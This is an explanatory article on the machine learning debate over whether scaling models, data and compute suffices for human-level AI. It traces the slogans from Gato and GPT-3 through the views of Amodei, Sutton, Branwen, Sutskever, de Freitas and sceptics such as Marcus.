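# "Scale is all you need" versus "scaling is not enough": what each side of the machine learning dispute claimed, and what the evidence shows

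## Background: what was scaled and how the argument began

The scaling debate is a dispute among machine learning researchers over how human-level artificial intelligence might come about. Advocates, a loose group, expected larger models, more data and more computation to be the main ingredients, perhaps the only ones. Sceptics held that existing methods lacked something essential that size would not supply. The disagreement began before the 2020s but became a public quarrel in May 2022, when DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, released a system named Gato. Most people remember the debate by two slogans, "scale is all you need" and "scaling is not enough".

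### The basic terms

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. For example, it can take the brightness of every pixel in a photograph and produce a score for "cat". The adjustable numbers in the arithmetic are called parameters. A toy model that estimates the price of a flat as *a* × floor area + *b* × number of rooms + *c* has three parameters, while the largest language models of the early 2020s had hundreds of billions. Training starts with random parameter values, compares the output for an example with the right answer, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. The examples are called training data, and they would be labelled photographs for the cat network and past sales for the flat model.

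Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a language model, a fair rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 10 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles that number.

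Language models of this kind train on next-token prediction. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The real next token serves as the answer, so nobody has to label the text. Loss measures how badly the prediction went, and equals −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the real next token. If the model gave the last word of "Jefferson was President after Washington" a probability of one half, the loss on that token would be 1 bit. At one eighth it would be 3 bits, and at certainty it would be zero. Researchers report the average loss over text they kept out of training.

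The best-known argument that intelligence could come from training a model to predict text is in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a long essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning that "e" is common and "z" rare lowers the loss to about 5, learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, even a very small drop in loss can reflect an important improvement. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" scores less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that chooses at random, yet any reader would notice the mistakes. People score roughly 0.7. Branwen argued that a model could close the last few tenths of a bit only by learning logic, common sense and an understanding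 of other minds, because nothing else would be left to learn. The figures are rough, and Branwen conceded that the argument had long felt "too much like a magic trick". A low enough loss may well require understanding, but no affordable amount of training is guaranteed to reach it.

The last term is the transformer, the network design that made very large language models practical. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it for machine translation. The standard designs before it were recurrent: they worked through a sentence one token at a time, each step waiting for the one before. A transformer handles all the tokens of a training passage at once and relates them to each other through an operation called attention. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. To work out what "she" refers to in "Janelle ate some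 ice cream, because she likes sweet things", it multiplies the query for "she" with the key of each token in view, which gives every token a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then averages the values using those weights. If "Janelle" scored 2 and two other words scored 0, "Janelle" would get a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. In matrix form:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> / √*d<sub>k</sub>*) *V*

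Here softmax converts the scores into weights, and dividing by the square root of the key length *d<sub>k</sub>* keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well.

Scaling depends on how many steps have to wait for each other. That number grows with the length of the text in a recurrent layer but stays constant in an attention layer, which suits graphics chips because they can do many multiplications at once. The drawback is that the number of comparisons in an attention layer grows with the square of the length. In English-to-German translation, the smaller of the two transformers that Vaswani and colleagues trained beat every earlier system, with about a sixth of the compute of the best previous single model. In English-to-French, only the larger one did. Both camps can claim the transformer as support, because it was a new idea and much of its value was that it got better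 results from the same compute.

### From GPT-2 to Gato

Enlarging neural networks had improved results before. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, dates the modern drive for scale to 2012, when an image-recognition network running on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom won a major competition with 40 percent fewer errors than its best conventional rival. He cites an estimate that the compute used for leading models has since grown four- to fivefold every year.

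The most important series of language models came from OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. It wrote passable paragraphs and showed some ability at tasks it had not been trained to do. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained it and seven smaller versions on 300 billion tokens each. The smallest had 125 million parameters. By the rule of thumb above, training the largest took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, more than ten thousand times the compute used for the bigger 2017 transformer.

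Surprisingly, GPT-3 could perform a new task from examples in its prompt. Until then, getting a language model to do this usually meant fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled cases. With GPT-3, a user could write a few English words with their French translations, add one more English word, and let the model continue the pattern, with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, and "few-shot" when the prompt held several examples, typically between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly with no examples and 71.2 percent with several, ahead of fine-tuned systems that also had to answer from memory. Larger models generally benefited more from examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, described the behaviour as mostly absent in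 GPT-2.

The results were uneven, though. GPT-3 trailed fine-tuned models on Natural Questions (29.9 percent against 36.6) and did poorly on several tests of inference and reading comprehension. A software bug had left some test questions in the training data. The team judged that this made little difference on most tests, but marked or withheld the doubtful scores.

That paper contains an early version of the 2022 argument. Other researchers had found that doubling model size improved results by only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. They concluded that ever larger hardware and data were "not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the record from 68.0 to 86.4 percent. Part of that gain came from the prompt, which included a few fill-in-the-blank examples showing that the answer had to be exactly one word. Without examples, GPT-3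 scored 76.2 percent. The same format lowered the smallest model's score.

Several large models came out within a few weeks of each other in spring 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions, and Google released PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. DeepMind released Chinchilla, a language model smaller than PaLM but trained on more text, and Flamingo, which answers questions about images.

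*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a transformer with 1.18 billion parameters, about 1/150 as many as GPT-3. The team kept it small so that it could control a robot arm in real time. Gato stood out for its range, handling 604 tasks with one set of parameters, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding conversations and stacking real blocks. The team converted all of its data into tokens. Text became word pieces, images became small square patches, button presses became whole numbers, and the forces in a robot's joints became one of 1,024 levels. Gato then predicted the next piece of text or the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. It learned the games and robot tasks by imitation, mostly from recordings of specialist programs that were still in training. The team found it best to keep only episodes that scored at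 least 80 percent of the specialist's best sustained level.

Gato reached at least half of the specialists' score on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Reed and colleagues also trained smaller versions with 79 million and 364 million parameters, and found that performance on the training tasks rose with size. This is encouraging for advocates of scaling, but it comes from only three model sizes and covers only tasks the models were trained on.

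The evidence on new tasks was thinner. The team held four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned a mid-sized Gato on a few demonstrations of each. Broad training clearly helped on two, both simulated control problems. On a navigation task it added nothing beyond training on similar environments, and on the Atari game *Boxing* a network with no prior training did best. Gato did much better in a robot experiment. All its earlier stacking practice had been red on blue, but after 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, the full-sized model succeeded 60 percent of the time, against 0.5 percent for a network trained from scratch. Gato could attend to only 1,024 tokens, sometimes just a few moments of a game. Learning from the prompt alone had made GPT-3 famous, but early attempts to teach Gato new environments this way brought no significant gain. The team's forecast was also modest. They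 expected that scaling up and refining the approach would yield "a useful general-purpose agent".

### Where the slogans came from

The argument began with a Next Web article published on 13 May 2022, *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI*, which compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games and suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not arrive in our lifetimes. The next day Nando de Freitas, a senior author of the Gato paper, answered on Twitter that it was "all about scale now", in a thread that The Next Web reprinted in full. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, both replied within days.

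"Scale is all you need" was already in circulation by then. It echoes the title of the 2017 transformer paper, which made the much narrower claim that a translation system could rely on attention and do without recurrence. *"All You Need" is Not All You Need for a Paper Title* (2025) counted such titles and found earlier examples in physics (2009) and machine learning (2015), then a steady stream of imitations after the transformer paper.

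The scaling version was at least partly a joke. In The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, a podcast interview from spring 2022, Caballero, a master's student at the Montreal institute Mila, said that a former intern had printed the phrase on a shirt together with "AGI is coming". Caballero posted a picture, and a colleague began selling the shirts to raise money for computing. Three days after de Freitas's thread, the researcher Alex Dimakis used the phrase more seriously, though with hedges. The Next Web's *Why does big tech think human-level AI will emerge from binary systems* quotes his post, in which he wrote that recent papers were bringing him round to the idea. He put "maybe" before the phrase and qualified its extension to general intelligence with "possibly" and "(?!)". By October, Alberto Romero (2022) was using the phrase in *Ultra-Large AI Models Are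 Over* to name an argument he did not accept.

The opposing slogan, "scaling is not enough", has no single author. Its nearest source is LeCun's reply of 17 May, which The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* summarized as the view that scaling is necessary but not sufficient. The slogan omits the claim that scaling is necessary, which makes LeCun sound more hostile to large models than he was.

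### Four questions inside the slogans

People could use these opposing slogans and still agree on all the facts, because "scale" might or might not include better data, longer memory or cheaper training, and "enough" depends on the goal. The dispute involves at least four separate questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to some and no to others.

1. Does loss keep falling predictably with scale? This is the narrowest of the four and the easiest to test. Brown and colleagues found that the trend seen in smaller models held for another hundredfold increase in compute, with only slight deviation. The fall itself is easy to overstate. Branwen put GPT-3's loss at half of GPT-2's, but that comparison appears to set a figure in bits beside one in natural-logarithm units; in the same units the drop is about a quarter, and the two models' test texts differed as well. Nor is a falling loss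 automatic. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists conditions for it, among them data so rich that a bigger model always has something left to learn, yet regular enough to be learnable.

2. Does lower loss bring the abilities people care about? Caballero separated "upstream" performance, the loss that training reduces, from "downstream" performance on tasks somebody wants done, and remarked that researchers could mostly predict only the former. The pronoun example shows why the two can come apart: a change too small to notice in the average may be the difference between sense and nonsense. GPT-3's average score across 42 benchmarks rose with size, but some individual tasks barely moved.

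3. Is the present kind of architecture enough, and what would count as a new one? GPT-3 had the same design as GPT-2 except for a change that let some layers attend only to nearby tokens. Few people would call that a new architecture. Most would say the transformer was one in 2017, although Branwen suspected that recurrent networks would have got there too, at greater expense. The same essay distinguishes a strong scaling hypothesis, in which a scalable architecture only has to grow, from a weak one, in which researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece and can then enlarge each piece. In 2020 Branwen's prime example of an organisation committed to the weak version was DeepMind, which two years later produced Gato. Without some agreement on what a new architecture is, either side can claim any later system as its own.

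4. How much progress comes from compute, how much from algorithms and how much from engineering? Even GPT-3, the purest case of "the same thing but bigger", needed more than a larger budget. Its makers filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to 570 gigabytes, removed near-duplicates, mixed in better sources and split the model across many chips because no single one could hold it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a workshop held after GPT-3's release, reports a participant's comparison with particle accelerators, which also take many teams with different skills to run. If that work counts as scale, the first slogan becomes much easier to defend, and also says much less.

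## What the advocates of scaling claimed

Most advocates counted some of that work as scale. Between 2017 and 2022, five of them described what they thought powerful AI would require, and all five named something besides size. They disagreed about which other ingredients mattered and whether researchers already had them.

### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, wrote a document in 2017 that he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei*. The idea was that clever new techniques matter much less than researchers like to think, and that only a few things make a real difference. Amodei thought he had listed seven:

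1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, and how broad a range it covers
4. the length of training
5. an objective function (the score that training tries to improve) that can keep scaling
6. normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range
7. conditioning, which keeps the training steps well behaved

He mentioned the last two together, as ways of keeping training numerically stable. They matter because a signal passes through many layers, and small changes compound. If each layer of a hundred-layer network enlarged its numbers by 10 percent, they would end up nearly 14,000 times bigger, and training would break down.

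Amodei gave next-token prediction and reinforcement learning as examples of objectives that scale. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and gets a reward when it reaches a goal, such as solving a maths problem or earning a good rating from a person.

Compute, quantity of data and length of training are the three items on Amodei's list that people usually mean by scale. The other four involve research to choose good data and a good objective, and engineering to keep training stable. Architecture isn't on the list, although normalisation is part of what makes a transformer trainable. The cleverness that Amodei dismissed was mostly in designing a special method for each problem. In 2017 some researchers still studied reasoning separately from language models.

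Amodei's best evidence concerned the breadth of the training data. GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series, learned from about a billion words of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction didn't help it much with other text. GPT-2 learned from all kinds of web pages, and its skills began to carry over to other text. Amodei remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression that nobody had taught it. But GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger than GPT-1, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from broader data.

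The account also depends on Amodei's memory of a document nearly nine years old. The document's date is a little uncertain, because he recalled writing it just after GPT-1, which came out in June 2018.

### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a similar conclusion from 70 years of AI history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded that general methods that make good use of computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. In chess, many researchers had tried to capture what people understand about the game, but they lost out to the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of positions. Go followed about 20 years later, when programs combined search with a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, which they learned by playing against themselves.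 In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that relied on facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

Sutton argued that researchers plan as if the compute available to them were fixed. Over a single project that is roughly true, so building in knowledge helps. Over a longer period, compute gets much cheaper. Suppose that expert knowledge improves a system as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, and that the price of compute halves every two years. A general method without that knowledge then catches up in less than five years. But the system with expert knowledge keeps its lead if it can use the cheaper compute equally well, so Sutton also needed to claim that built-in knowledge complicates a system and eventually holds it back. His four cases support that claim, but he picked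 them as prominent examples and didn't look for cases in which knowledge and compute had worked well together.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week with such a case in *A Better Lesson*. The image-recognition networks that Sutton praised use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in a picture. People designed it that way because a cat looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks wrote that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

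Brooks also argued that people who claimed to have removed human knowledge from a system had often moved it elsewhere. One network had mistaken a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Any driver knows that stop signs are red, but the network had no built-in way of recognising a colour under different lighting. Engineers could fix this with an enormous set of carefully labelled pictures, but Brooks thought that would build in human knowledge, as writing a colour module would. He said the same of designing the network, its training routine and chips to suit it. He wanted researchers to count everything a system required, including human ingenuity, money and electricity. He noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

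Brooks was right that people remained heavily involved. Sutton hadn't quite denied it. His essay allowed for convolution, and he wanted researchers to go on inventing, so long as they invented general methods of search and learning. Their real disagreement was about how specific the built-in part should be. On convolution, the evidence shifted in Sutton's favour fairly quickly. By 2020, Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* could cite transformers that competed with the best specialised image networks after training on enough data.

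Brooks's worry about hardware has also held up poorly. He cited reports that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. But companies bought many more chips, and the compute used to train leading models kept growing several-fold a year. That growth made training too expensive for individuals and even for large university departments, as he had warned.

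Sutton's essay didn't mention language models. It ended by calling for systems that can make discoveries as people do, rather than systems that contain what people have already discovered. A model trained on human writing doesn't clearly belong to either category, and Sutton returned to the problem six years later.

### Branwen, Sutskever and the two scaling hypotheses

Branwen's 2020 essay is the fullest statement of the advocates' case. According to its strong scaling hypothesis, a scalable architecture only has to grow and train on varied data for more sophisticated behaviour to appear, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks at once. "Scalable" here means that researchers can apply the design in much the same way to many kinds of problem. Branwen compared this growth to the human brain, which looks much like an enlarged primate brain.

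The weak hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, holds that researchers must find a separate algorithm for each ability of a mammalian brain, such as memory or exploration. Once they have them all, it holds, going from a rat-level system to a human-level one is mostly a matter of size. The word "weak" is slightly misleading, because both hypotheses predict huge and expensive systems. They differ over whether the search for algorithms is largely finished. Supporters of the strong hypothesis would therefore buy computers with the large sums that supporters of the weak one would still spend on neuroscience.

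Branwen mainly argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. To explain why a network would learn to understand text, he compared two ways of doing sums. A network can memorise answers in a table, or it can learn the procedure for addition. The table is easier to learn at first. But there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and the table has to grow with every new sum in the training text, while the procedure stays the same size. With enough sums, predicting the next one takes less of the network's capacity with the procedure than with the table. A network that is too small, or whose data is too narrow, may only memorise answers. If Branwen was right, new abilities can appear rather suddenly as models grow, and variety in the data matters as well as quantity. He offered this as his best guess about an unsettled question in the theory of neural networks.

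He listed several ways in which the argument could fail in practice:

- Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists.
- Models might have to grow by an absurd factor before they picked up anything except surface patterns.
- The architecture might be unable to learn abstraction at any size.
- A model might go on absorbing facts forever, because each new fact lowers the loss a little, and never get round to reasoning.

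Branwen thought GPT-3 had answered these doubts. It did weaken them, because the model had learned to pick up new tasks from its prompt and the loss was still falling. But GPT-3 was a long way from human-level prediction, so it did not test the argument about what happens at that level. Branwen also said that nobody, as far as he knew, had quantitatively predicted GPT-3's abilities or could say what a larger model would learn.

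He also thought that GPT-3 needed more than greater size. He called its design obsolete, complained that it could process too little text at once and was trained only on text, and blamed its poor arithmetic partly on the way it split numbers into tokens. When asked whether such a model was part of AGI, he answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part." He imagined a successor that was a transformer 100 times the size, trained on 100 times the data, including video and robotics data. It would be part of a system that learned and planned across thousands of tasks. In 2025 he added a note saying that this was roughly what had happened.

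Branwen also quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, on why deep learning had taken so long to succeed. Sutskever thought the ideas had been around for years, but the field had lacked data, compute and finally "conviction", by which he meant the belief that "the right stuff, which already exists" would work with enough data and compute. His remark was about the past, and was fair about image recognition, but Branwen extended it to the future. He thought that Google and DeepMind had the money and the people to build GPT-3 and didn't do so because they lacked that belief.

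In an interview that Branwen also quotes, OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the big surprise of the company's program for the video game *Dota 2* was how well existing methods worked at sufficient scale. But the team had also done a good deal of work specific to that game.

### De Freitas's thread

De Freitas's thread of May 2022, as The Next Web reprinted it, had three main parts. He began with the two lines that everyone remembers, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the same post he said what he meant by scale. The task was to make models:

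- bigger
- safer
- more efficient in their use of compute
- faster at sampling, that is, at producing output
- better at remembering
- able to handle more modalities, such as images and sound
- trained on "INNOVATIVE DATA" (his capitals)
- able to learn both offline, from recordings, and online, from their own fresh experience

The list ended in dots, so he evidently didn't think it complete. Only one of the eight items is size.

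In the second part, De Freitas wrote that solving these "scaling challenges" would deliver AGI, and that research on them was needed. His example was S4, a method for giving models a longer memory. He thought the field could do without philosophy about symbols. Many critics of neural networks held that a machine needs built-in rules and symbols to reason. De Freitas replied that symbols are tools in the world, and that large networks have no trouble creating and using them.

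De Freitas used the third part for acknowledgements. He wrote that Sutskever and Sutton were right, although he found Sutton's lesson sweet rather than bitter. He had learned it a decade earlier from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

The one piece of research that de Freitas named, S4, was a new kind of architecture and a possible replacement for attention, but he counted it as part of scaling. S4, which researchers at Stanford had introduced the year before, carries forward a compact summary of the text it has processed so far, so the computation it needs grows much more slowly with the length of a text than a transformer's does. De Freitas's list also matched Gato's known limits in memory and speed.

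VentureBeat simplified de Freitas's position, reporting that, according to him, Gato "simply needs to be scaled up". It quoted the list of challenges but left out the sentence about needing research. Marcus, who named the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", was more careful. He conceded that the name wasn't entirely fair and that de Freitas knew bigger models wouldn't be enough.

De Freitas still claimed more than the evidence supported. He declared "The Game is Over" even though he went on to list unsolved problems, and the Gato experiments did not show that solving them would be enough for AGI. He also gave no evidence for his remark about symbols.

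### The same people in 2025 and 2026

In the same month as the thread, Branwen returned to his hypothesis in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), where he wrote that the trends had held and that scaling was still a minority view among researchers. He also predicted that models would stop gaining parameters for a while, because DeepMind's Chinchilla had shown that the largest models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. He expected laboratories to spend their compute on more training instead, a sign that advocates were already asking for more than bigger models.

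Branwen later added notes on how his predictions had turned out. Some had held up, including the spread of neural networks to tabular data, where older methods had long dominated. But he had also expected scale to bring three benefits more or less automatically: models that keep learning while in use, image models that resist pictures altered to fool them, and simple networks that work without attention. By 2025 nobody was using continual learning in practice, although he thought research still supported it. Resistance to altered images remained unproven, and networks without attention were still clearly inferior. All three may yet work at a larger scale, so these misses don't refute the strong hypothesis, but they show that its best-known defender could misjudge what scale would bring within three years.

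Sutton had become a critic of the models that other people used his essay to defend. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models learn to say what a person would say, but don't learn what will happen in the world when they act. He argued that predicting tokens isn't a real goal, because it changes nothing outside the model, and that without a goal no action is right or wrong. He also objected that a model in use doesn't adjust itself when events surprise it. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and no one can put all of that into the training data in advance.

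As a compromise, Patel suggested starting with a language model, which already contains a great deal of human knowledge, and then letting it learn from experience. Models trained in roughly this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that nothing ruled this out in principle, but said that in practice people who start from human knowledge get locked into relying on it. He also set mathematics apart, because a machine can work out mathematical consequences by computation but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. On that view, even spectacular results in mathematics wouldn't be evidence against his position.

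Sutton thought language models were partly an example of the bitter lesson and partly a violation of it. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2019. He also partly conceded Brooks's point, perhaps without meaning to, when he told Patel that neural networks generalise well because researchers have fiddled with them until they do.

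Sutskever's position changed more. By November 2025 he had left OpenAI and was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence. He told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said it was now time for research again, "just with big computers". He thought a model with 100 times the scale would be different, but he didn't believe it would transform everything.

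His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He suspected that companies make this worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests they want to score well on. He thought the present approach would go some distance and then "peter out", and that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

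Journalists took this to mean that scaling was over. Two days after publishing *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), The Decoder added an update saying that Sutskever had clarified his position on X. He wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder described this as walking back his comments, but he had also told Patel that current systems would continue to improve, so the retreat was smaller than that description suggests.

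Sutskever's view calls for caution, partly because he declined to say what the missing principle was, so nobody outside his company can judge it. The company would also benefit if ideas mattered more than computers, because it had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals. He reasonably pointed out that the original transformer experiments used no more than 64 graphics chips. But as Patel replied, the transformer became famous only after people had tested it at much larger scales.

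Amodei, by contrast, told Patel in February 2026 that he held the same hypothesis as in 2017 and had seen very little that conflicted with it. He said the main change was that reinforcement learning now scaled too, with scores on maths contests and many other tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Each doubling of training time therefore adds about the same number of points, so steady improvement requires rapidly growing amounts of training. Patel noted that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like the ones for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. Amodei relied partly on other companies' published charts and partly on Anthropic's internal results.

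Amodei and Sutskever were describing the same shift. Amodei counted it as a success for his list, which had included reinforcement learning from the start. Sutskever told Patel that he wouldn't even call it scaling, and asked whether it was the most productive use of the compute. They disagreed mostly about what "scaling" covers. Amodei's version is hard to refute because almost any method that improves with compute can count as "an objective function that can keep scaling".

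Amodei admitted it was puzzling that models need trillions of words when people learn to speak from a tiny fraction of that. He suggested the reason is that a person starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts from random numbers, so training has to cover some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in a lifetime. Sutskever had considered the same idea and found it plausible for vision and movement, but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for them. This seems to be their most substantial disagreement, and neither had an experiment that would settle it.

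Amodei still grew more confident. In 2019 he gave scaling about a 50 percent chance of leading to what he now calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". By 2026 he put the chance of that happening within ten years at 90 percent. He attributed half of the remaining doubt to disasters such as a war over Taiwan, and the rest to work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Amodei runs a company that sells these models, so his forecast needs the same caution as Sutskever's.

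Two other heads of laboratories sounded less certain. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that there is another architecture to find. Altman expected it to be as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them. Fourteen months earlier, he had said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus presents the new remark as a concession, and it may be one, but in the words Marcus quotes, Altman doesn't say that AGI is impossible without a new architecture.

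Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). He also saw a roughly 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas were still missing. If Branwen described DeepMind correctly in 2020, Hassabis's view is a move towards scaling. The same article reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures.

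### Three readings of the slogan

"Scale is all you need" can mean at least three things. The strongest claim is that engineers need only add compute and data to today's methods, with no further research. A weaker claim is that the field needs no new paradigm beyond training large neural networks on broad data, but still needs a lot of ordinary research on things like memory, data and efficiency. The weakest of the three is that scale has contributed more than anything else, though important new ideas may still be necessary.

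None of these authors claimed that scaling made further research unnecessary. Sutskever came closest in 2019, when he said, in a remark that Branwen quotes, that deep learning would do "amazing things" if people gave it compute and data. He was enthusiastic about the method but didn't say that research could stop. Branwen's one-sentence definition of the strong hypothesis also sounds like that claim, but his complaints about GPT-3 show that he didn't mean it that way.

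| Advocate | Reading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | No new paradigm, 2017 to 2026 | Data quality, the objective and stability are on his list; he says the hypothesis hasn't changed |
| Sutton | Main driver, 2019 and 2025 | Credits computation with the biggest advances; says the field still lacks good methods for generalising |
| Branwen | No new paradigm, 2020 to 2025 | Expected better architectures, more kinds of data and planning, all around a large network |
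| Sutskever | No new paradigm at first; main driver by 2025 | Said the right ideas already existed; later said that something important was missing |
| De Freitas | No new paradigm, 2022 | Called for research on a list of problems and said that solving them would deliver AGI |
| Altman | No new paradigm in early 2025; unclear in 2026 | Said OpenAI knew how to build AGI; later bet on a new architecture |
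| Hassabis | Split about evenly between no new paradigm and main driver, 2026 | Put the chance that big ideas are missing at roughly 50 percent |

I am least sure about counting Sutskever as an advocate of scaling. He credits scaling with the progress of 2020 to 2025, but his view of the years ahead seems close to LeCun's in 2022, that scaling is necessary but not sufficient. Sutton also fits awkwardly, because he would put the computation into a different kind of learner.

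It is also unclear where ordinary research ends and a new paradigm begins. De Freitas treated a possible replacement for attention as one more scaling challenge, while Altman called a change of roughly that kind a "mega breakthrough".

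## What the sceptics claimed

The sceptics disagreed with each other at least as much as the advocates did. Marcus wanted to add symbols to neural networks. LeCun wanted networks that learn how the physical world works, and François Chollet thought the field was measuring the wrong thing. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist accepted most of the advocates' argument but rejected one step. None of the four wanted to abandon deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

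### Marcus and the case for symbols

Marcus set out his argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, two months before Gato. He began by saying that deep learning is good at recognising patterns. His phone could find an old photograph of a rabbit because the picture resembled other photographs of rabbits, and a mistake would have done no harm. He thought the method failed on cases unlike its training examples, and that some of those cases are dangerous. For example, a Tesla driving itself had failed to recognise a stop sign that a person was holding up in the middle of a road, and the driver had to take over.

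Marcus gave several reasons why more data might not fix this. Scaling laws, the formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute, describe how well a model predicts words, and he didn't accept that predicting words well amounts to comprehension. The laws are also only observed trends, like Moore's law for computer chips, which held for decades and then arguably slowed. He saw early signs of trouble in recent results from DeepMind and Google, where larger models were more fluent but had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His point about comprehension is the strongest. Trends can end, but that is no reason to expect the scaling trend to end before models reach human level.

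Marcus proposed bringing back symbol manipulation, the basis of ordinary software and of most early AI. A symbol is any pattern that stands for something, as the binary number 01000001 stands for the letter A. He stressed that a program must not only have symbols but also operate on them as algebra does, with variables that can take any value. Given *x* = *y* + 2 and *y* = 12, it computes that *x* is 14, and the same rule works for a value of *y* that nobody has tried. A network that learns from examples may do well on similar cases and badly on very different ones, while a rule doesn't depend on that similarity.

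His best evidence came from a 2021 competition to play *NetHack*, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, so memorising a map is useless. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a score of 3 to 1. This was an upset, but it was only one game, and Sutton's essay predicts that systems with built-in knowledge will win early on.

Marcus wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods, usually called neurosymbolic systems. He argued that much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and that a machine shouldn't have to learn it all again from scratch. Symbolic systems also do arithmetic reliably, and people can inspect them and check them mathematically. He counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a search through a tree of possible moves. Sutton had used Go as evidence for his own view, since search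 is one of the general methods he recommends. In 2018 Marcus had compared deep learning to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches, and he repeated the passage in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022).

In May 2022, answering de Freitas, Marcus put more weight on compositionality, the ability to work out what a whole means from its parts and how they fit together. His example in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* was DALL-E 2, which could depict an astronaut riding a horse but got "a red cube on top of a blue cube" wrong. Swapping the two colours leaves the same words in the phrase, so a system that only tracks which words and shapes go together can't tell the two scenes apart. An earlier model did better on this phrase. Marcus said that Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker had described such failures in 1988, and that the failures had persisted despite an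 enormous growth in data and parameters. He thought it foolish to assume that further growth would remove them.

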